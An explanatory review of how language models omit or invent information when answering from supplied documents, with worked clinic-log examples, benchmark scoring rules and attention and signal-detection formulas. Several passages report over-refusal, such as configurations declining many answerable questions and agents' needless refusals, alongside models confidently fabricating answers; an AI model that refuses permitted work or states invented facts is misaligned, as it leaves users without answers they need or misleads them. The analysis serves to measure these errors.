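# Omission and hallucination errors in language models: how distractors and model size affect each

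## What omission and hallucination errors are

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to what a user types. People often use these models to answer questions from a document they supply, such as a contract or a patient's chart. The two kinds of error that matter most in that work are omission and hallucination. An omission occurs when the document contains the requested information but the answer either describes it as absent or leaves it off a list. A hallucination is a claim in the answer that the document does not support.

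Researchers have never agreed on what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any content that the source does not support, and as language models improved, it came to cover false statements of every sort. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest mixed such errors with answers that openly express doubt. Error rates from papers that define the word differently are not comparable.

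### One log and four answers

Here is an invented clinic log for one patient on one morning.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:10 | Triage. Blood pressure 148/92, pulse 88 |
| 08:40 | Blood pressure 141/88 |
| 09:15 | Blood pressure 132/84, after medication |
| 10:05 | Discharge. Blood pressure 126/80 |

Suppose a user gives a model a log of blood pressure readings and asks for the one at discharge, which is 126/80. If the model answers "the log has no discharge reading", it commits an omission. If it answers 148/92, a reading in the log from another time, it commits an intrusion. In other cases, the intruding value belongs to another item or place. If it answers 119/76, which appears nowhere in the log, it is hallucinating. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduces its experiments with a similar run of readings, because only their place in the sequence distinguishes the earlier values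 from the correct one.

Which error a response contains depends on whether the information was in the input and what the model output. A question is answerable if the supplied text contains the answer and unanswerable if it does not. The log does not include respiratory rate, so a question about respiratory rate is unanswerable. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying that the text does not contain the information.

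| Model's output | Answerable: blood pressure at discharge | Unanswerable: respiratory rate at triage |
|---|---|---|
| The right value | Correct (126/80) | Cannot occur |
| "The log does not say" | Omission | Correct abstention |
| A value from elsewhere in the log | Intrusion (148/92) | Intrusion (88, which is the pulse) |
| A value found nowhere in the log | Hallucination (119/76) | Hallucination (16) |

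"The log does not say" is correct when the answer isn't in the log and an omission when it is, so a system can look careful just by saying it often. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question-answering systems on Korean policy reports, one configuration cleanly refused all ten unanswerable questions in every run, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) examines the same trade-off by posing each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct option and once with another wrong option in its place. Declining to answer the first version is a "false abstention", which corresponds to an omission. Choosing any substantive option in the second is a "false commitment", which corresponds to answering a question when the answer isn't in the log.

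### Hard cases

The answer 148/92 omits the right value and reports a wrong one in its place. Researchers classify this kind of error differently. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models long streams of values that kept replacing one another. When the models were asked for the latest value, 56.1% of errors were older values of the right category, 42.5% were failures to produce any value, and only 0.2% were values absent from the stream. They call only that 0.2% hallucinations. *Context Rot* (2025), by the database company Chroma, placed a target sentence in a long text among near-copies of it and counted answers drawn from the near-copies as hallucinations. By Chroma's rule, about 57% of the errors in Chattaraj and Raj's data would be hallucinations, even though the models' answers would be the same. Treating intrusion as a separate class avoids this problem,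 as long as one also checks how each study classified it.

The same difficulty arises in clinical studies. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that used "severe" instead of "moderate" for a patient's narrowed heart valve, and classes this as a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* has a third class besides hallucination and omission, inaccuracy, which could reasonably include this kind of word substitution.

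If a user asks for all the blood pressure readings in a log and the model returns three of the four, it has made one omission and no hallucination, since every value it gave is correct. If the model adds "these are all the readings", it has also made a false claim about the log. Strictly, so has a model that answers "the log has no discharge reading" when there is one. That denial would also count as a hallucination under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, which includes any observable false claim. Classing it as an omission separates it from an invented reading, which gives the user a wrong number rather than none.

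A request for "all the readings" specifies what a complete answer contains, but identifying omissions in a summary requires judging what is important. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, counts only missing information that is important, and notes that including unimportant data can make a text less useful. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, similarly counts missing content only if it is necessary for safe and effective care. Some papers classify omissions as hallucinations. *HAD* (2025) lists "information omission" as a type of hallucination, and *Two Causes, Not One* (2025), on models that describe images, uses "omission hallucination" for cases such as a model denying that a visible spoon is there.

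Suppose the model answers the discharge question correctly and adds that doctors often treat high blood pressure with diuretics. This is true, but the log doesn't mention it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. The added sentence is factual but not faithful. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) calls such content in summaries "factual hallucinations". In a harder case from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives Google's founding year as 2001, but the model answers 1998, the true year. When the task is to answer from the text, both count as hallucinations. Even if the added information is true and perhaps helpful, the user asked what the document contains and cannot tell from the answer which parts came from somewhere else.

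The last case is a refusal on policy grounds, as a model might give if the log contains medical data. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, distinguish three grounds for declining: the question has no available answer, the model lacks confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Only the first two concern whether the model found the reading. A policy refusal leaves the user without the number, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to read the log, so it shouldn't count as an omission. Excluding these refusals makes little difference in tests with harmless text. Chroma recorded 69 refusals to attempt the task in 194,480 calls.

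Wen and colleagues call it partial abstention when a model says it cannot answer and then suggests an answer anyway. One configuration in *MARO* did something close to this on most unanswerable questions, admitting the gap and then offering related information. Whether that configuration looks well behaved or overconfident depends on whether such responses count as abstentions or answers.

### Text in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

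A language model can draw on its prompt, the text it is given, and on its weights. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The prompt included no document, so the model was answering from its weights. In that setting, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement.

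Omission is much harder to define when a model answers from memory than when it answers from a supplied text. Anyone can check whether a supplied text contains a fact, but an outsider cannot inspect a model's weights to see whether the fact is there. Kim and colleagues therefore rephrase the question many times and treat the knowledge as accessible if any version brings out the right answer. Because omission is clearer for supplied text, and distractors are primarily a feature of the prompt, the question of how distractors and model size affect the two errors is mainly about supplied text.

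A model can still answer from its parametric memory when it should use the text it was given. *MemGuard* (2026), a paper on assistants that store facts about their users, describes a case in which a search of the stored facts returned nothing, but the model answered that the user had two siblings. *MemGuard* calls this "parametric memory intrusion". It is a hallucination as defined above, because the value came from outside the text.

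### Context windows, attention and distractors

A model's context window is everything it can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a page for developers in the AI company Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text used in training. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's newest models accept a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words. According to the same page, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

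The whole window stays available to the model as it reads, but using the right part of it is difficult. The model does this through attention, which *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes in three steps. From its current position in the text, the model scores every earlier position. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one (these are temporary, unlike the trained weights in the previous section). It then averages the contents of the earlier positions, counting each in proportion to its weight.

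The second step, called softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the discharge reading in the log scores 3 and the other three readings score 1 each, then, ignoring the rest of the log, the discharge reading gets a weight of 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. The average is therefore mostly 126/80, with a small contribution from each of the other readings. Because the weights must sum to one, adding another reading reduces the weight of the existing ones, even if its own score is low. A real model performs many such operations, in units called attention heads, and stacks them in layers with further processing in between. The weights in one average therefore don't determine whether the final answer is right.

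A distractor is any material in the input that is not the answer. Usage varies here as well, and Chroma keeps the word for text on the same topic as the answer and calls the rest "irrelevant content". The term hard distractor captures this difference, meaning one that resembles the answer closely enough to pass for it. The 09:15 reading is a hard distractor for the discharge question, and a paragraph about parking would be an easy one. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measures how distracting a passage is. They gave a model a question with one irrelevant passage, told it to abstain if the passage held no answer, and scored the passage by the probability that the model would answer anyway. One of their examples pairs a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth with a passage giving his eldest son's. Passages with higher scores also lowered accuracy more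 when placed beside the passage that contained the answer. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model then denied that there was an answer or gave a wrong one.

Distractor load is the amount of distracting material, which researchers count in items, in tokens, or in items that a model could confuse with the target. These counts can differ widely. In the largest version of Wang and Sun's test, each of 46 categories receives 400 values, and the model must report the last value in each. The stream holds 18,354 outdated values, but only 399 of them are direct rivals for any one category. Accuracy still fell when Wang and Sun raised the number of rivals but kept the input length constant. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) similarly separated resemblance from length by adding to each source either documents on its topic or unrelated ones of about the same length. With four added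 documents, gpt-5-mini's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7% when they were on the same topic, but only to 74.8% when they were unrelated. Two other models showed no consistent gap, so resemblance is not always the larger factor.

### What "scale" can mean

Scale usually means the number of parameters, but for many current models that number is ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token, so it has both a total and an active parameter count. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains that the total count determines how much memory the model occupies, while the active count influences how much computation it takes to run. The name Qwen3-235B-A22B gives both counts, 235 billion total and 22 billion active. Which count is used affects results. Chattaraj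 and Raj found that total parameters accounted for 49% of the variation between models in recalling the first value of a stream, while estimated active parameters accounted for 30%.

In other papers, scale means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For models that use all their parameters on every token, *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) gives the common approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, training a 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on ten trillion. A third quantity is the amount of reasoning at answer time, the intermediate text that some models write before they reply, which can grow while the number of parameters stays the same. Below, scale means the number of parameters unless another quantity is named.

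### The central question

Omission and hallucination errors depend on how readily a model answers as well as how well it reads. A model that always replied that the log had no such reading would never hallucinate but would omit every reading that was there, while one that always supplied a number would never omit a reading but would invent a respiratory rate whenever someone asked for one the log lacked. If extra distractors or parameters change how readily a model answers, one error can fall while the other rises, even if distractors make reading harder and larger models read better.

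There is some reason to doubt that omission and hallucination errors rise and fall together. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with questions about facts that were in a set of documents and about things that were not. Models that were good at finding facts could still be prone to inventing them, and a model's family predicted how well it resisted inventing them better than its size did. However, Roig's score for finding facts mixes omissions with wrong answers. Chattaraj and Raj counted failures to produce a value separately from invented values, and varied the number of competing values across models from 1 billion to 2.5 trillion parameters. But they pooled the counts across all model sizes and numbers of competing values, which hides how each error changes with either factor. For now, those effects have to be worked out from studies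 that each cover part of the question.

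## How tests count the two errors

A test can count an error only if its questions give the model a chance to make it. If every question is answerable, the test can't show what the model does when the text has no answer. The model also can't omit an answer if none of the questions has one. A low rate of one error may therefore be weak evidence about the rate of the other.

### Planted facts and invented entities

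In a common test for long texts, the tester inserts a sentence into a long document, such as one giving an invented patient's discharge reading, and asks the model for the reading. The tester can then lengthen the document, move the sentence or, as Chroma did, add near-copies of it. Because the tester wrote the sentence, they know the right answer and know that the text contains it. Any failure is a grounding error, the general term for a failure on an answerable question, whether the model denied that the reading was there or gave another patient's.

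Testers measure fabrication by asking about entities that do not exist. The tester makes up a patient, company or drug, checks that the name does not appear in the documents, and asks the model for one of its properties. Any specific answer is a fabrication, and the fabrication rate is the share of unanswerable questions that get a specific answer. RIKER, the method behind Roig's comparison of models, includes such questions.

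This design is easy to score because no specific answer can be right, but a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. The difficulty depends on how closely the question fits the text. A question about a patient whose name appears nowhere in a log is probably easy to reject, while one about the respiratory rate at triage is harder because the log has a triage entry with two other measurements.

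### The same question with the answer removed

If a test mixes planted facts with invented entities, its answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in topic and wording, and either difference could affect how often a model declines. A paired design removes these differences by asking the same question twice, first with the answer present and then with only the answer deleted. With the clinic log, the tester asks for the discharge reading, deletes the 10:05 line, and repeats the question. A model that makes neither error answers 126/80 the first time and abstains the second. If a model declines equally often in both versions, the answer's presence does not affect how often it declines.

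*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* applies the design to 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question has four substantive options plus "I abstain from answering". One of the four is correct in the first version of the question, and none is correct in the second. Eight models, all set to high reasoning effort, answered each version three times, which produced 9,312 responses.

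| Model | Right option (answer present) | Wrong option (answer present) | False abstention (answer present) | False commitment (answer absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63.0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6.4% | 89.7% |
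| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6.0% | 91.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0.0% | 98.5% |

The paper does not list the "right option" and "wrong option" columns, but readers can calculate them to within about a point from the metrics it does list.

The models with the fewest false abstentions have the most false commitments. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. If a model abstained at random on a fixed share of questions without reading the options, its two error rates would add up to 100%. For the eight real models, they add up to between 89% and 98.5%. Signal detection theory separates how readily a model answers from how well it detects that the correct option is missing, and by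 this measure the models differ greatly in the first and only slightly in the second.

ChatGPT Astra looks better in the answer-present columns. When it picked an option, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Sol found the correct option more than half the time, yet it abstained on only 2.1% of questions when that option was removed. Some of its correct picks must have been guesses, but even if it recognized only a third of the correct options, it could have noticed their absence far more often than it did.

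The test supplies no source text, so the models answered from memory. A "false abstention" here may mean that the model did not know the answer, rather than that it overlooked a reading in a log included in the prompt. The results are therefore good evidence of how willing the models are to answer, but weak evidence of how well they read. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, and the wrong options were tested only by automated checks.

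AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark, also relies on deleted text. It gives a model an original text and a copy with some pieces removed, and asks for the missing pieces. With the clinic log, the model would see all four entries, then a copy without the 09:15 line, and would have to name that line. This tests whether a model can compare two texts to find a gap the experimenter made, whereas an omission occurs when the model itself leaves out something from the one text it was given. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other, so AbsenceBench scores are not omission rates.

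### Lists, precision and recall

When a user asks for a list, one answer can contain both errors. Suppose a log has four blood pressure readings, and a model asked for all of them returns three plus two invented ones. Recall is the share of the true items that the model returned, here 3/4, and omissions lower it. Precision is the share of the returned items that are true, here 3/5, which falls when the model adds invented items. Many papers report the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, which is 0.67 here and does not show which error was larger.

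Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, measured precision and recall separately. They gave five models 52 scientific articles from five fields and compared the extracted facts with a list that one of the three researchers had compiled by hand. The main type of error depended on the request. Asked for single facts about method, such as the statistical technique or the variables tested, most models added too much. GPT-5.4, for instance, had a recall of 78.6% and a precision of 69.9%. On consolidated lists of study details, such as countries and sample sizes, nearly everything the same model listed was right, with a precision of 94.8%, but it left some items out, with a recall of 86.9%.

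Tan and colleagues also varied how much the models read at once. A model either received all nine to eleven articles from a field together, roughly 107,000 to 176,000 tokens, or read one article at a time and then combined its own results. The figures below are for the consolidated lists of methods, variables and the relations between them.

| Model | Recall, all together | Recall, one at a time | Precision, all together | Precision, one at a time |
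|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.8% | 72.5% | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 49.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5-122B | 39.9% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 61.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.1% | 62.9% | 50.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 39.1% | 51.2% | 50.9% | 61.0% |

Every model's recall was 12 to 22 points lower when it read the articles together than when it read them one at a time. Precision fell less than recall in each case, though only a point less for Qwen 3.5-122B, and Gemma 4's precision rose. Tan and colleagues describe one-at-a-time reading as often raising recall but lowering precision on the hardest tasks, but on these lists that happened only with Gemma 4. The comparison suggests that surrounding material causes more omissions than additions. It does not isolate the effect of distractor load, because reading one article at a time also splits the work into more steps.

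A model can have low precision without hallucinating. If the user wants each reading with its time and the model swaps the 08:40 and 09:15 readings, two of the four pairs are wrong. Precision and recall both fall to 2/4, although the model invented no value and left none out. Precision and recall also fall when a model attaches a real effect size to the wrong pair of variables, an error that counts twice in Tan and colleagues' scoring.

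Asking for a total instead of a list can hide both errors. A model that misses one item and invents another will still give the correct total. In Tan and colleagues' tests, reading one article at a time gave better lists of study details than reading them together (an average F1 of 83.1% against 78.7%), but the final figures computed from those lists were correct less often (33.3% against 45.0%).

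### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and neither gives a wrong value for an answerable question.

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right value | 65 | 95 |
| Answerable: omission | 35 | 5 |
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 95 | 65 |
| Unanswerable: fabricated answer | 5 | 35 |
| Accuracy over all 200 | 80% | 80% |

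Both models get 160 of the 200 questions right. The cautious model makes 35 omissions and 5 fabrications, and the eager model's counts are the reverse. A test with only the answerable questions would score them 65% and 95% and miss all of the eager model's fabrications.

The two models tie because half the test questions are answerable and half are not. If nine in ten of a user's questions are answerable, the eager model is right 92% of the time and the cautious one 68%. If only one in ten is answerable, the eager model is right 68% of the time and the cautious one 92%. Someone choosing between them needs both error rates and a rough estimate of how often the documents will contain the answer.

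A model's hallucination rate depends on the denominator. The eager model fabricated 35 answers, which is 35% of the unanswerable questions, 17.5% of all questions, 27% of the 130 specific answers it gave, and 87.5% of its errors.

### What the hallucination rate divides by

The choice of denominator matters a good deal in AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test is closed-book, meaning that models receive no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

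If c, p, i and a stand for the numbers of answers with those four grades, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second formula, the hallucination rate, measures how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it did not answer correctly. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. That share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the proportion of questions the model did not answer correctly.

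Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The hallucination rate covers only the 32.8% of questions the model failed to get right, so the model answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly. The newer model attempted more questions, and its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, while its hallucination rate rose by nine points.

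Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much weaker model than Fable 5.1. This means Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered nearly the same share wrongly, but its hallucination rate is 72.6%. Haiku's rate is lower because it usually declined to answer the many questions it couldn't get right. Artificial Analysis tested the two models many months apart, so a gap of a point or two between them means little.

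Artificial Analysis' rate is a sensible measure of what a model does when its knowledge runs out. But as accuracy improves, the denominator shrinks to the questions the model still doesn't answer correctly, which are presumably the harder ones. Two models' rates therefore describe their behavior on different sets of questions. The share of false answers among all responses, or among attempted answers, is a better measure of how often an answer will be false.

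The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. According to Artificial Analysis, it drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum reasoning setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. That implies a hallucination rate near 57% for the most accurate model on the list. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model whose name suggests it has 1.7 billion parameters, is close behind at 8%.

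A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Still, AA-Omniscience has no penalty for declining, so it counts hallucinations but not omissions.

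### Where the scoring goes wrong

All these figures depend on answers being graded correctly, and many tests leave the grading to another language model. Tan and colleagues checked their grading model against two people on 100 examples. The people agreed with each other on 93%, and where they agreed, the model matched them on 85%. Some of the mismatches may have been about an answer's level of detail rather than its correctness, but grading errors could still produce a gap of a few points between precision and recall. Scores also depend on how strict the grading rules are. On records that link a study's population to its size or location, the average F1 was 20.7% when only exact matches counted and 71.3% when answers could have more or less detail than the reference. Jackson and colleagues picked their grading model because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives. Artificial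 Analysis has since replaced it, which is another reason to be careful when comparing old scores with new ones.

A simpler method is to search each answer for phrases such as "not mentioned" or "no information" and count any match as an abstention. This can miscount answers in both halves of a test. "The log does not mention a discharge time for the ward, but the last reading was 126/80" is a correct answer that the search would count as an omission. "No respiratory rate is listed, so it was probably 16" contains a fabrication, but the search would count it as a proper abstention. A model that often explains its answers would then appear to omit more and fabricate less than it does. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* avoids this problem by making abstention one of the options, but it therefore doesn't measure whether models abstain when no such option is offered, as in ordinary use.

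A model's memory can distort results on tests that supply a text. If the planted fact is true and well known, a model may give it without having read the document, which hides an omission. If the tester removes the fact, the model may still give the true value from memory. This counts as a fabrication, although it is weak evidence that the model tends to make things up. Using invented facts avoids both problems. Closed-book tests have a similar problem when a model has seen the questions during training. The new AA-Omniscience drops the 600 questions published from the old version, and Artificial Analysis compares scores on the new version's public and private questions. At launch in October 2026, the average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points. Since the public questions were new then, that figure is mainly useful as a baseline for detecting leakage later.

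Intrusions are the easiest errors to misclassify, and studies differ in how they count them. Suppose ten of the eager model's 95 right answers had been intrusions. A scorer that checks only whether the right value appears would count them as omissions, raising that total from 5 to 15. One that counts every wrong value as a hallucination, as Chroma does, would raise hallucinations from 35 to 45. One that checks only whether the value is in the text might count all ten as correct. For numbers and names, searching the source for the wrong value is usually enough to tell an intrusion from an invention, so a test can report the two separately with little extra work.

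## What theory predicts as distractors are added

Adding distractor pages to a prompt doesn't remove the answer, so they can cause an error only by interfering with the search for it or by changing how readily the model answers. Researchers have described both effects with short formulas, but the formulas give different predictions about which type of error should increase and how much a larger model should help.

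### Dilution of attention

Suppose the discharge reading's attention score is D points higher than that of each of N distractors. If every distractor scores s, softmax gives the discharge reading a weight of

weight = e^(s+D) / (e^(s+D) + N·e^s) = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−D))

With D = 5, the discharge reading's weight is about 0.94 among 10 distractors, 0.60 among 100 and 0.13 among 1,000. Even among 1,000, the reading has the highest score, and its weight is about 148 times that of any single distractor. But the distractors together make up 87% of the average that the attention head passes on.

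The weight falls to one half when N reaches e^D, which is about 148 for D = 5. To keep the weight constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of N, so ten times as many distractors require about 2.3 more points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) both derive this requirement. It is fairly mild, since increasing the gap from 5 to 12 would raise the halfway point from 148 distractors to about 163,000.

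However, the gap can't grow forever. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if a transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses softmax attention and a fixed vocabulary, its scores have a ceiling and a floor, so every item's weight must approach zero as the text grows. They also measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head of two Google models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The average was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. D = 5 is therefore plausible for an average head, and perhaps too high, since the target's lead over a typical distractor can't exceed the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

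But the heads with the largest gaps may matter more than the average head. The largest gap in any head was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. With a gap of 14.8, it would take about 2.6 million distractors to halve the target's weight. If a model retrieves information mainly through a few heads like that, dilution hardly matters at the context lengths people use.

Dilution also depends on the use of softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* analyzes an alternative that gives exactly zero weight to items far enough below the top score, so adding more of them takes no weight from the others. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with log N. This recovered much of the accuracy that its small retrieval model had lost in large collections.

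Hard distractors reduce attention to the target more than easy ones do. If distractor i scores D_i points below the target, it adds e^(−D_i) to the denominator, so a distractor 1 point below adds about as much as 55 distractors 5 points below. For example, the 09:15 reading could reduce attention to the discharge reading as much as a whole paragraph about parking would.

The formula does not determine which error the model makes. If most of the average comes from unrelated text, the signal from 126/80 is weak, and the model may answer that the log has no discharge reading. If most of it comes from other blood pressure readings, an intrusion seems more likely.

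### False matches

Distractors can also cause errors by passing as the answer. Suppose each one does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them passes is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.001, this probability is about 10% with 100 distractors and 63% with 1,000. To keep it at 10% with 1,000 distractors, p would have to fall to about 0.0001.

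P is the chance that the model has a false match, which isn't quite the chance of an error. On an unanswerable question, there is no right value to choose instead, and the model may report the patient's pulse as a respiratory rate. On an answerable question, a false match causes an intrusion only if the model chooses it over the right value. False matches cause omissions only if the model declines to answer when candidates conflict.

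Real distractors are rarely independent. If a thousand distractors are copies of one misleading record, either all of them match or none do, so the chance of at least one match stays at 0.1%. Readings in a log are somewhat similar, because a model that ignores the word "discharge" may accept every reading, while one that uses it accepts only the right one. This dependence makes a false match less likely than the formula suggests, but it concentrates the errors on certain questions.

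The probabilities also differ between distractors. If one lookalike has p = 0.3 and 1,000 other paragraphs each have p = 0.00001, the total probability is 31%, nearly all of it from the lookalike. p may also rise with N if the model reads each item less well in a longer text.

### Sensitivity and the answering threshold

Unlike either formula, signal detection theory includes the decision to answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, and describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

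Suppose a model answering questions about a document forms a single number for its evidence that the text contains the answer, and answers only when that number is above a threshold. Across questions, the number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when the answer is absent or d' when it is present. The value d' therefore measures sensitivity, or how well the model distinguishes the two cases. If the answer is present but the evidence is below the threshold, the model omits it (a miss), and if the answer is absent but the evidence is above the threshold, the model fabricates one (a false alarm).

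If the threshold is 1 unit above the "absent" mean, the model gives a false alarm on about 16% of unanswerable questions, because about 16% of a bell curve is more than one standard deviation above its mean. With d' = 2, the threshold is 1 unit below the "present" mean, and the model misses 16% of the answers that are there. With d' = 3, the threshold is 2 units below the "present" mean, and misses drop to 2%. False alarms stay at 16% because neither the "absent" curve nor the threshold has moved. A model that reads better can therefore omit far fewer answers while fabricating just as often.

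This result depends on how sensitivity improves. Because d' is measured in standard deviations, it also rises from 2 to 3 if the means stay the same and the standard deviation shrinks by a third. The threshold is then 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, and both errors fall from 16% to 7%. Increasing model size would therefore reduce only omissions if it strengthened the evidence for right answers, but would reduce both errors if it made the evidence less noisy.

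Researchers estimate these quantities from two observed rates, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two means. In the first example, the threshold stays fixed relative to the "absent" mean, but c falls from 0 to −0.5 because the midpoint shifts as d' rises from 2 to 3. The fall in c therefore doesn't reflect a greater willingness to answer.

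*AgentAbstain* (2026) estimates both quantities for AI agents given some tasks they should carry out and others they should decline. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d' rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion moved toward acting. By the formulas above, needless refusals fell from about 21% to 9%, while failures to decline rose from about 29% to 34%. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d' hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion again moved toward acting. A new model can therefore improve on one error and get worse on the other. These comparisons don't establish that size is the cause, since successive models differ in many ways.

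If the model checks N distractors and answers when any of them exceeds the threshold t, its false-alarm rate on unanswerable questions is 1 − Φ(t)^N, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. This is the false-match formula with p = 1 − Φ(t). The table shows results for d' = 3, first with the threshold left at 1 and then with it raised just enough to hold false alarms at 16%.

| Distractors | False alarms with threshold at 1 | Threshold that holds false alarms at 16% | Answers below the raised threshold |
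|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 2.12 | 19% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 2.92 | 47% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.58 | 72% |

Raising the threshold turns false alarms into misses, even though the model reads each item as well as before. If the threshold stays at 1 and there are 100 distractors, the model answers nearly every question, but on about a third of the answerable ones it reports the value of a distractor that has more evidence than the target. With the same number of distractors, a model with a high threshold would make mostly omissions, while one with a low threshold would make mostly intrusions and fabrications.

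Real models don't score items one by one and compare them with a single number, so the table's percentages are only illustrative.

### The strongest distractor

The thresholds in the table rise slowly because the highest of N draws from a bell curve rises slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, built a theory of attention on this fact. They assume that the target's attention score is at most γ and that the distractors' scores are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the target's weight falls below some minimum ρ, accuracy is at most a base level a₀. With the usual softmax, they prove that

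accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ((γ + ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)) / σ)^N

The proof relies on the fact that a single distractor can push the target's weight below ρ if it outscores the target by ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). The Φ term is the chance that a given distractor falls short of that margin when the target has its maximum score, and its Nth power is the chance that all N distractors do.

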